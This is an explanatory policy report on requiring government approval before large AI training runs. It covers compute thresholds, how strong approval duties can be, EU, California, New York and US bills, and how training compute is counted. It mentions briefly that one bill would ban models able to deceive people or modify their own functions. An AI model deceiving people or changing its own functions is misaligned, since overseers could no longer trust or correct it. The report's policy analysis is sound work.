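# Mandatory government approval of large AI training runs: how it would work and what it would change

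## What is an approval requirement for training runs?

An approval requirement for training runs forbids a developer to start training an AI model without a public authority's consent if the training will use more than a set amount of computation. Prior approval is an old form of regulation, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares it with the work of the US agencies that clear aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Approval of AI training is unusual because the authority must judge a plan for a model before there is a model to test. By contrast, patients in trials have already taken a drug by the time a medicines regulator decides whether it may go on sale.

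### What happens in a training run

A model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a design that determines how those numbers turn an input into an output. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) explains that the weights start out random, and that the model can do nothing useful at that stage. During training, the computer runs some data through the model, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next piece of data.

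Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns general knowledge from a huge and varied body of data, mostly from public sources. Post-training then refines the model through methods that include fine-tuning, which is more training on examples of a particular task, and reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and its weights are adjusted to favour what scored well. Both stages change the weights, so both are training, but a law could count only pre-training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended doing so, partly because fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training. That figure describes the models of 2024 and can't be used to estimate the share for a run in which reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation.

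A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Reaching that total would take one A100 about 530,000 weeks at top speed, or more than 20,000 of them half a year. Real runs need more chips or more time, since chips rarely work at top speed.

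A developer can estimate this total before the run because it depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data, which the developer chooses. The developer also has a strong reason to estimate it accurately, because a large run uses tens of thousands of chips for months. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, based on a 2024 price they called optimistic.

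The model's abilities are harder to predict before the run. Researchers can predict its loss, the average error in its predictions, fairly well, because loss falls in a regular way as compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Abilities improve less smoothly. During the development of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, small versions scored near zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. They may be right, but the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, cares far more about whether it crashes than about how close it came to avoiding the crash. Post-training makes abilities even harder to predict, since it can add as much ability as a five- to twentyfold increase in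 training compute would. So the one fairly reliable number the authority has before the run is the planned compute, which measures what goes into the model rather than what it will be able to do.

### Where the idea came from

Licensing entered the American debate in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate committee that a US or global agency be created to license the most powerful AI systems, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported. He would have required a licence above a certain level of capability, which nobody can measure in advance. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for legislation. According to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" would have to register with an independent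 oversight body, and a licence would depend on having programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) took this to mean that only licensed companies could work on such models. The framework contains no compute threshold, and it would license companies rather than individual training runs. By May 2025, Altman was among the executives urging senators to take a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. OpenAI changed its position again in September 2026 and called for binding national rules, as Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) reported.

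The link to compute owes more to academic work. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed safety standards and better information for regulators. It also considered requiring licences to deploy a model, and perhaps to develop one, but only for activities with a real chance of large-scale harm where other approaches looked inadequate. Heim and Koessler then argued that compute is a useful measure because it is easy to quantify, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and it rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts small firms and universities. But compute is a very crude measure of risk, because it is only loosely related to loss, as loss is to ability and ability is to risk. It also misses some dangers altogether. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool far smaller than the giant models, produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours once researchers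 set it to look for poisons. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted to use compute as an "initial filter" to select models for closer examination, with the choice of safeguards depending mostly on tests of the models themselves.

### Four duties, from records to refusal

People use "licensing" for rules of very different strength. An example makes the differences easier to see. An imaginary developer, Calder, plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a country whose threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Its data is ready, its rented chips become available on 1 March, and its lawyers file whatever the law requires that morning.

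Under a record-keeping duty, Calder can start the run on 1 March as planned, without filing anything. It must keep a record of how much compute the run used, which chips it ran on, what security was in place and what the tests found. An official may ask for these records later, perhaps to investigate something that has gone wrong.

Under a notification duty, Calder must tell the authority about the run but can start it the same morning. The revoked executive order worked roughly like this, requiring companies to report planned training above the threshold along with their security measures. A legislature can add a waiting period, so that Calder might file on 1 March and start on 1 April. The delay gives officials time to read the notice and ask questions, but they can stop the run only if another law gives them that power.

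Under routine approval, the chips are idle on 1 March. Calder files an application and may begin the run only when the authority confirms that the application meets a published list of conditions. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that such a list might include adequate protection of the model against theft, registers of risks and incidents, and a risk assessment before each new run. If Calder has met every condition, the authority must consent, so only the date of approval is uncertain.

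Routine approval can still be strict. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a five-step security scale from RAND, a US research institute. A company at the third step could probably keep out organised cybercriminals, but Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached it. A published condition requiring that step would have stopped every large developer in the world at the time, without any official exercising judgement.

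Under discretionary approval, Calder still applies on 1 March and waits, but the authority may refuse even if Calder has met every published condition, because officials judge the run too dangerous or the evidence too thin. Calder can no longer tell from the published conditions whether it will be allowed to train the model. Belfield has something like this in mind for the later stages of regulation. He compares it with the consent needed for some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches, and argues that a run should not go ahead if regulators cannot be assured that its risks are low enough.

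Belfield would phase in the approval requirement. Developers would first notify the government of planned runs. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, possibly as a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. In the last stage, they would need approval. He expects the risk assessment to add little burden, since companies plan such runs carefully anyway. That is plausible for the paperwork, but much less so for the time spent waiting for approval. At Heim and Koessler's price, Calder's run costs about $210 million in chip rental. If it was to last ninety days, each idle day wastes more than $2 million, unless the chips can do other work in the meantime.

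It also matters a great deal whether the licence covers the company or a single run. If it covers the company, as in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, Calder could already hold one on 1 March and start the run that morning, even under a demanding regime. If each run needs its own permit, Calder has to apply every time.

### Before training, before internal use, before release

Governments can apply any of these duties at different points in a model's life. The most familiar is release, when the developer opens the model to customers or publishes its weights for anyone to download. In June 2026, for example, the White House informally asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. Governments can also apply the duties earlier, when the developer's own staff start using a finished or nearly finished model,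 or earliest of all, before training begins.

Smith describes a scheme with several licences, using Microsoft and OpenAI as examples. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where large-scale training takes place, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer that model to customers. He adds that a government could require only the last licence and still regulate training, by granting it only to models whose developers had trained them securely. That rule would not cover a developer that never meant to release its model.

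The argument for requiring approval before training is that a model can cause harm before its release. A thief, such as a foreign intelligence service, can copy the weights during training, and a rule that applies only at release would not prevent that. Anderljung and colleagues add that developers test models on contract workers and use them internally long before public release, and that some models may never go on sale because the developer profits from what they produce. Accidents can also happen during training, and at least one did in 2026. There are precedents for control at the development stage. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

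These arguments support different powers. The danger of theft is a reason to check the developer's security before the run. An inspector can do this without knowing anything about the future model, and a routine approval would be enough. The danger from internal use is a reason to require approval after training and before internal use, when there is a model to examine. The danger of accidents during training supports conditions on how the developer contains the system. Only the belief that some models should not exist, however well guarded, directly supports a power to refuse the run.

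The strongest objection to requiring approval before training starts is that officials must decide when they know least. A developer can describe the planned model, its data and its precautions, and can extrapolate from smaller models, but nobody can test the model yet. Officials who know much less than the applicant may come to depend on the applicant's view of the risk. Anderljung and colleagues, who broadly support regulation, also warn that rules written too early may lock in a poor understanding of the technology, burden safety research along with other work, and entrench the large companies that can afford to comply.

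Heim and Koessler, who treat compute as an initial filter, argue that cruder measures of risk should trigger milder requirements, and a ban on starting without approval is one of the strictest. A defender of prior approval can fairly reply that compute only decides who must apply, while the authority judges the application on other grounds. But in Heim and Koessler's scheme, the second, better assessment relies mainly on tests of the trained model, which are still months away when a developer applies to start training.

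One way round this is to approve the run in stages. Smith would tie a licence to tests at regular intervals during training, so consent on 1 March would let Calder begin but would not guarantee that it could finish. The authority could then stop the run in May based on tests of the half-trained model, but by then Calder would have spent most of its $210 million and the model could already be worth stealing.

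## Which laws and bills come closest to requiring permission to train?

None of the main laws aimed at large AI models requires a developer to get a government's consent before training. The European Union, California and New York all use compute thresholds, but a developer that crosses one only has to notify officials or publish information. Some American bills would go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closest to requiring a training permit, although press accounts disagree about whether it would actually require one. A milder bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would make federal testing compulsory.

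| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Threshold (operations) | Trigger | Duty | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | In force | Over 10^25 | Developer knows the model has crossed or will cross the threshold | Notify the European Commission within two weeks | No consent needed; the Commission can act later | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
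| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10^26 | Start of training, with more duties at release | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | No consent needed | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 | Much as in California | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No consent needed | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
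| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Over 10^26 (10^23 for some biological models) | Planned or current training | Report to the Commerce Department | No consent needed | None stated in the order |
| S. 2938 | In committee | Over 10^26 | Steps to start training; release | Take part in Energy Department testing | No consent needed; taking part is enough | At least $1 million a day |
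| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | In committee | 10^25 | Development, then release | Stop during a pause; afterwards hold a charter, file plans and get approval before release | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of the charter |

### Laws that require a notice or a published plan

Among the laws in force, the EU's AI Act gives officials the earliest warning of a training run. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable, which puts it in the Act's class of models with systemic risk. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. A developer books its chips well ahead, so it usually knows before the run begins.

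Calder, the imaginary developer with a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP due to start on 1 March, would therefore probably have to send its notice in February, but it could start on time without waiting for an answer. Calder may also argue that its model doesn't belong in the class despite its size, and the Commission may reject the argument. That dispute is about which safety duties apply to the model, and Calder can keep training in the meantime. The Commission's strongest power comes later, when it can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the EU market.

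California's SB 53 applies once a developer has begun to train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and manages the dangers of using a model internally. Calder would write its own framework and decide which precautions its run needs. If it broke those commitments, California could fine it up to $1 million per violation, which is less than Calder would lose by leaving its chips idle for half a day.

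New York's RAISE Act follows much the same pattern. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and gives them less time to report incidents.

The American reporting rule that Trump revoked was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The order covered training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, whether or not anyone had planned a large training run on them. An expired bill from the previous U.S. Congress used the same threshold to define a covered data centre.

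The order did not give officials the power to refuse a training run. Trump's own Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, created a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. China's filing rules also apply when a service reaches the public rather than when training starts.

### A compulsory test without a pass mark

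In 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licences for AI companies. Their 2025 bill, S. 2938, would instead create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over the code, training data and weights. They could not release such a system without complying. The programme would offer classified tests, including red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a system misbehave, and then give the developer a formal report on the risks.

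This resembles approval before release, but the system doesn't have to pass anything. A developer complies by taking part and supplying what the department asks for. Suppose the department reported that, in the tests, Calder's finished model gave real help with designing a biological weapon. Calder would still have met its obligations and could release the model the next day. Officials would need some other law to stop it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* fairly describes the programme as a "mandatory federal review system", though the review doesn't decide whether a developer may release its model.

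The department might still gain some power to delay a release. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and doesn't define how long a developer must take part. Officials could insist that Calder's participation was incomplete and that a release would therefore be illegal. A court might disagree, but if Calder released the model anyway, it would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. Over a year, the minimum fine would total $365 million, well above the $210 million that Calder's training run costs in chip rental.

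It is less clear whether the bill would apply before training. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system, "including by taking steps to initiate a training run". That suggests Calder would have duties before 1 March. But the bill defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and Calder's system would not yet meet that definition on 1 March. Even on the broader reading, the department would see the plans early but would have no power to refuse them. The ban on release also does not cover internal use, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer.

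The U.S. Senate bill treats licensing only as something to study. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware. The bill's programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to "potential nationalization". The secretary could propose a different definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted it. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

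The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter lists no later action. A much broader draft AI law from the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes a title that uses the same section headings as S. 2938, "obligation to participate" and "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program".

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require

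Sanders announced his bill on 3 September 2026, three weeks before he and Casar introduced it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause, and later regulate, a much larger class of "advanced" AI, which matters most for ordinary training runs.

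The sponsors have described the scope of the permanent ban in two ways. A one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Their press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Under this narrower wording, the ban might not cover a model that only equals people or that exceeds them in fewer domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. S. 2938 has a stricter definition but uses it only for study. It requires that a superintelligence be able to work autonomously for long stretches, match people in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control.

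The pause on advanced AI would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). During the pause, Calder could not get permission for its run even with a perfect safety plan, because no official could yet grant it.

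Accounts differ about what would happen after the pause. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a permitting process that would give AI companies credentials to work on advanced systems. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, mentions only federal approval before deployment. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

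These accounts conflict much less if they describe different stages of one process. Stan reports that companies would need the department's charter both to develop advanced AI and to sell it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* likewise reports that companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute such models, and that the models would need approval before deployment. A company without a charter could not lawfully train an advanced model, so the bill does require permission to train, which the Associated Press left out.

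But the charter is issued to the company, not for each training run. If Calder already held one, it would have to file a plan before its run, but these accounts don't mention any requirement for officials to accept the plan before training starts. On this reading, the bill combines a licence for the company, a notification for each run and prior approval for each release. A company entering the field would therefore need permission to train, but a chartered company probably wouldn't need it again for its next model.

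The least certain part is whether a run would have to wait for the department to accept the plan. Roll Call reports that the department would write the rules on plans. If the bill leaves enough room, a cautious secretary could make acceptance a condition of starting. Calder would then need approval for each run after all, though a more relaxed secretary could later reverse the decision.

The threshold may also be adjustable. Stan and Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, both give a figure of 10^25. Wilkins reports that the secretary would define "advanced" AI and could adjust a rolling threshold as the technology changes. These accounts are compatible if 10^25 is a starting point. That would give one official a power that S. 2938 reserves for Congress.

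Penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill are far heavier than in any existing AI law. Tom's Guide reports prison terms of up to 20 years for certain decision-makers who recklessly violate the law, as well as forfeiture of assets and intellectual property. Companies could lose their charters, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Wilkins also reports ten-year bans on individuals working in the industry, and says the department would have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, so its inspectors could see more than the developer included in its plan.

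The bill could discourage a training run even if no official refused one. Roll Call reports that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody can be sure before a run whether the finished model will have these abilities. Calder could hold a charter, file an honest plan and still produce a model that it would have to change or delete. If its executives could go to prison for recklessly taking that risk, they would have a personal reason to avoid the run.

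ControlAI, a campaign group, has a clearer proposal for permission to train. Its policy plan, which is not a bill, would require developers to obtain a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework that relies on charters, as the Sanders–Casar bill does. A Senate draft reported in September 2026 would let the federal government block models. That is weaker than requiring developers to ask first, because they can carry on until officials notice a problem and act.

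### Why opponents object

Competition with China is one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions, according to the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. If American developers stop and Chinese developers continue, a pause may change who builds the most powerful systems without preventing them from being built. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and that the United States leads China "by a lot". According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

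The sponsors answer that the bill would also direct the government to seek such agreements, and Sanders compares the task with Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. That comparison supports a treaty better than this pause. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to limits on both countries, whereas Calder would have to stop on the day the bill became law, whatever China did. A defender can reasonably reply that the leading country is best placed to stop for a while, and Trump's own account of the lead supports this. But a lead would last only a limited time during a pause, and this pause has no end date.

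The two sides disagree about which danger is worse. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. He said that the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Someone who believes that has little reason to want the United States to stay ahead of China on that path. People who think catastrophe is unlikely would see the pause as almost certain to do serious harm by letting China take the lead.

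Some people who share the sponsors' fears also think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. He had earlier urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable, verifiable deal.

The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments, and Trump has attacked what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar replies that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't show that the rules should apply before training begins. S. 2938 would be binding and would still let Calder start training on 1 March.

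The way the pause ends is also a weakness. The president nominates the heads of cabinet departments and the Senate confirms them. A president who opposed AI regulation and left the new department without staff would prolong the pause, which is the strictest rule. But the same president would control federal prosecutors and might not enforce the pause at all. Developers would then have to decide whether to break a law that a later administration could enforce against them.

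### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Sanders–Casar bill and S. 2938 both expire when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors must reintroduce them.

The result makes hearings and committee votes on a training pause much more likely, since Democrats will choose what the committees consider. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence to top her party's agenda "on day one". Wilkins reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is helping to promote the bill, but that moderate Democrats may not support it. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group of Democrats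 seeking compromise and another seeking sweeping regulation.

Passing the bill into law is much harder. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic majority would still need four Republicans or a change in the rules. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, including about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat votes to override. Unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans break with him on this issue, a compulsory pause has little chance before his term ends in January 2029.

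Public concern about AI may not mean that people support training permits. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But Landes reports that the local ballot measures on data centres were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Voters who object to a data centre for these reasons may have no view on whether its owner should need a permit to train a model.

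Compulsory testing has better prospects than permission to train. S. 2938 has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, and Blackburn's draft contains similar provisions. ExecutiveGov reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up AI oversight bills. Trump could veto a testing law too, but its supporters would start with more Republican votes. Democratic leaders have not decided how Congress will handle AI. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, did not rule out a special AI panel, but some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own powers.

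States may act sooner, as Lau and colleagues suggest, because Democrats also took full control of six more state governments. The California and New York laws show that a state can demand information from developers without federal help. A state could also try to require consent for training inside its borders, but Calder could then rent its chips elsewhere.

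## How is the compute of a training run counted?

Under the laws now in force, developers count their own training compute. They can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of data, or from the number of chips and how long they run. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, which is close enough for a run far above the threshold. The total can vary much more depending on whether it includes related computation, such as that used to generate training data or to train an earlier model that the new one imitates.

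Calder's run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is far enough above the threshold of 10^26 that most of these choices would not change whether it needs consent. But suppose Calder also plans a smaller model, Wren, whose training compute is closer to the threshold.

### Counting from the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the computer makes a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the usual shortcut for the total:

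training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those that the model uses for a given token.

The 6 comes from adding up the operations per weight. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about four, two to carry the error back to earlier layers and two to work out how much the weight should change.

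Wren has 10^12 active parameters and will train on 2.6 × 10^13 tokens. Its training compute is therefore 6 × 10^12 × 2.6 × 10^13, or 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP.

The word "active" matters because many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the model. If Wren had 10^13 weights and used a tenth of them for each token, a developer who put all the weights into the formula would get 1.56 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the correct figure.

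The shortcut also leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. Leaving it out usually makes little difference. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on passages of 131,000. For this model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the shortcut and 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller calculation, a gap of about 6%. They recommend a fuller formula if developers start to train mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens.

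The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the AI Act. They allow the shortcut only if a model has far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. This condition excludes hardly any models. For a passage of 131,000 tokens, one-twelfth is about 11,000, so even a model with a million parameters would qualify.

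The factor of 6 is wrong for some kinds of training. If a developer freezes some of the weights while training the rest, each frozen weight takes only about four operations per token, because the chip doesn't have to work out how to change it. The factor is too low for some image models, which apply the same weights to many parts of a picture, so the number of weights is a poor guide to the amount of work.

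### Counting from the chips

The second formula needs no details of the model:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Calder rents 50,000 chips for Wren, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to that of Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is 40%, so the chips perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 1.73 × 10^24 FLOP a day. After 90 days, the total is just under 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP, almost exactly the same as from the first formula. The run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 on day 6 and reaches 10^26 on about day 58.

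Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers to know in advance. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. At 20%, Calder's chips would perform 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is below the threshold, and at 60% they would perform 2.3 × 10^26. Calder should therefore measure utilisation in small test runs rather than use a typical figure.

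To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. The European Commission does not count this repeated work. If Calder repeated the whole forward pass, its chips would perform about eight operations per weight and token instead of six, for a total of about 2.08 × 10^26 FLOP, but Calder would still report 1.56 × 10^26. Chip failures have a smaller effect, as Erben and colleagues estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 reduced utilisation by about 1%.

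Erben and colleagues prefer the chip-based method for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals little about a model's design. However, chip records show how much computation was done, but not its purpose. If a law excludes some techniques from the count, the developer has to separate their compute from the rest, perhaps by running them on different machines. Erben and colleagues would ask developers for both estimates, since a large gap between the two would be a reason to look more closely.

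### How accurate are the estimates?

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier research cited in the paper never found a gap of more than a factor of two, but the spread among these 23 models suggests that the gap is sometimes larger.

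The study proposes averaging the two estimates to decide which side of a threshold a run falls on, but it uses two different averages. The main text uses the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates' product, and the annex uses the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. If one method gives 0.85 × 10^26 FLOP and the other gives 1.19 × 10^26, the geometric mean is just above 10^26 and the harmonic mean is just below it. Few runs would fall in such a narrow gap, but a law that requires consent needs to specify which mean to use.

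Averaging also can't correct a mistake that affects both estimates. If Calder leaves its reinforcement learning out of both the token count and the chip hours, the two methods will give the same total, and it will be too low.

The European Commission lets developers choose their method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%. They must report the estimate to two significant figures and explain how they got it. For Wren, Calder would report 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.1 × 10^26, all above the threshold. A reported 8 × 10^25 would be below the threshold, but the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^26, which is above it.

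Outsiders' estimates have much larger errors. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, uses published figures where it can and otherwise estimates compute from what is known about a model or its hardware. It considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, its "likely" estimates to within a factor of 10, and its "speculative" estimates to within a factor of 30. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these ranges are 90% confidence intervals, so the true value should fall outside them about one time in ten.

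Even a confident estimate of Wren's compute would range from 5.2 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. An authority with only public information could not tell whether Calder had needed consent. It would need Calder's records and a way to check them, perhaps with the company that rents out the chips.

### Adding post-training

Suppose Calder's post-training takes 30% as much compute as its pre-training. That adds about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP and brings Wren's total to 2.03 × 10^26. Wren's pre-training alone exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and the same 30% ratio would cross it only because of post-training, with a total of 1.04 × 10^26.

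Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning uses little compute. They also saw no empirical basis for a combined total, because scaling laws described the effect of pre-training compute. Their third reason was that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which would mean recounting each time.

The argument that post-training uses too little compute to matter has weakened the most. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure Heim and Koessler knew of was about 14% of pre-training compute. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, report an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, mainly to improve its reasoning. They admit that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. They now favour counting all computation that directly contributes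 to changing the final model's weights, at any stage of training. That rule is better because a developer could otherwise avoid the threshold by moving work from pre-training to post-training.

The rule still has to specify which parts of reinforcement learning count, since both generating the model's attempts and adjusting its weights take compute. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the adjustments would have missed more than 99% of that compute.

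The effect on Wren is smaller but still large. Suppose all of its post-training is reinforcement learning, and it generates four tokens for every token it learns from. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or two operations per weight, so generating four takes eight operations per weight, while learning from one takes six. More than half of the 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP of post-training is therefore spent generating attempts, and a count that left this out would put Wren at 1.76 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 2.03 × 10^26.

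### What belongs in the total?

The EU and California both define training compute broadly. The European Commission tells developers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, with exceptions such as safety tests. California's shorter definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to the law firm Orrick's guide to SB 53, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

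| What the developer does | European Commission guidelines | California SB 53, as Orrick describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule | Counts |
| Generates private training data | Counts, including samples it throws away | No mention |
| Trains a small model to imitate a large one | The large model's training does not count | No mention |
| Fine-tunes another company's model | New duties if the work exceeds a third of the original compute | Fine-tuning counts, with no stated minimum |
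| Merges several models | Training of all the merged weights counts | No mention, unless this is a "material modification" |
| Abandons an experiment | Does not count if it only taught people something | No mention |
| Uses less precise numbers | Every operation counts equally | No mention of precision; integer operations also count |

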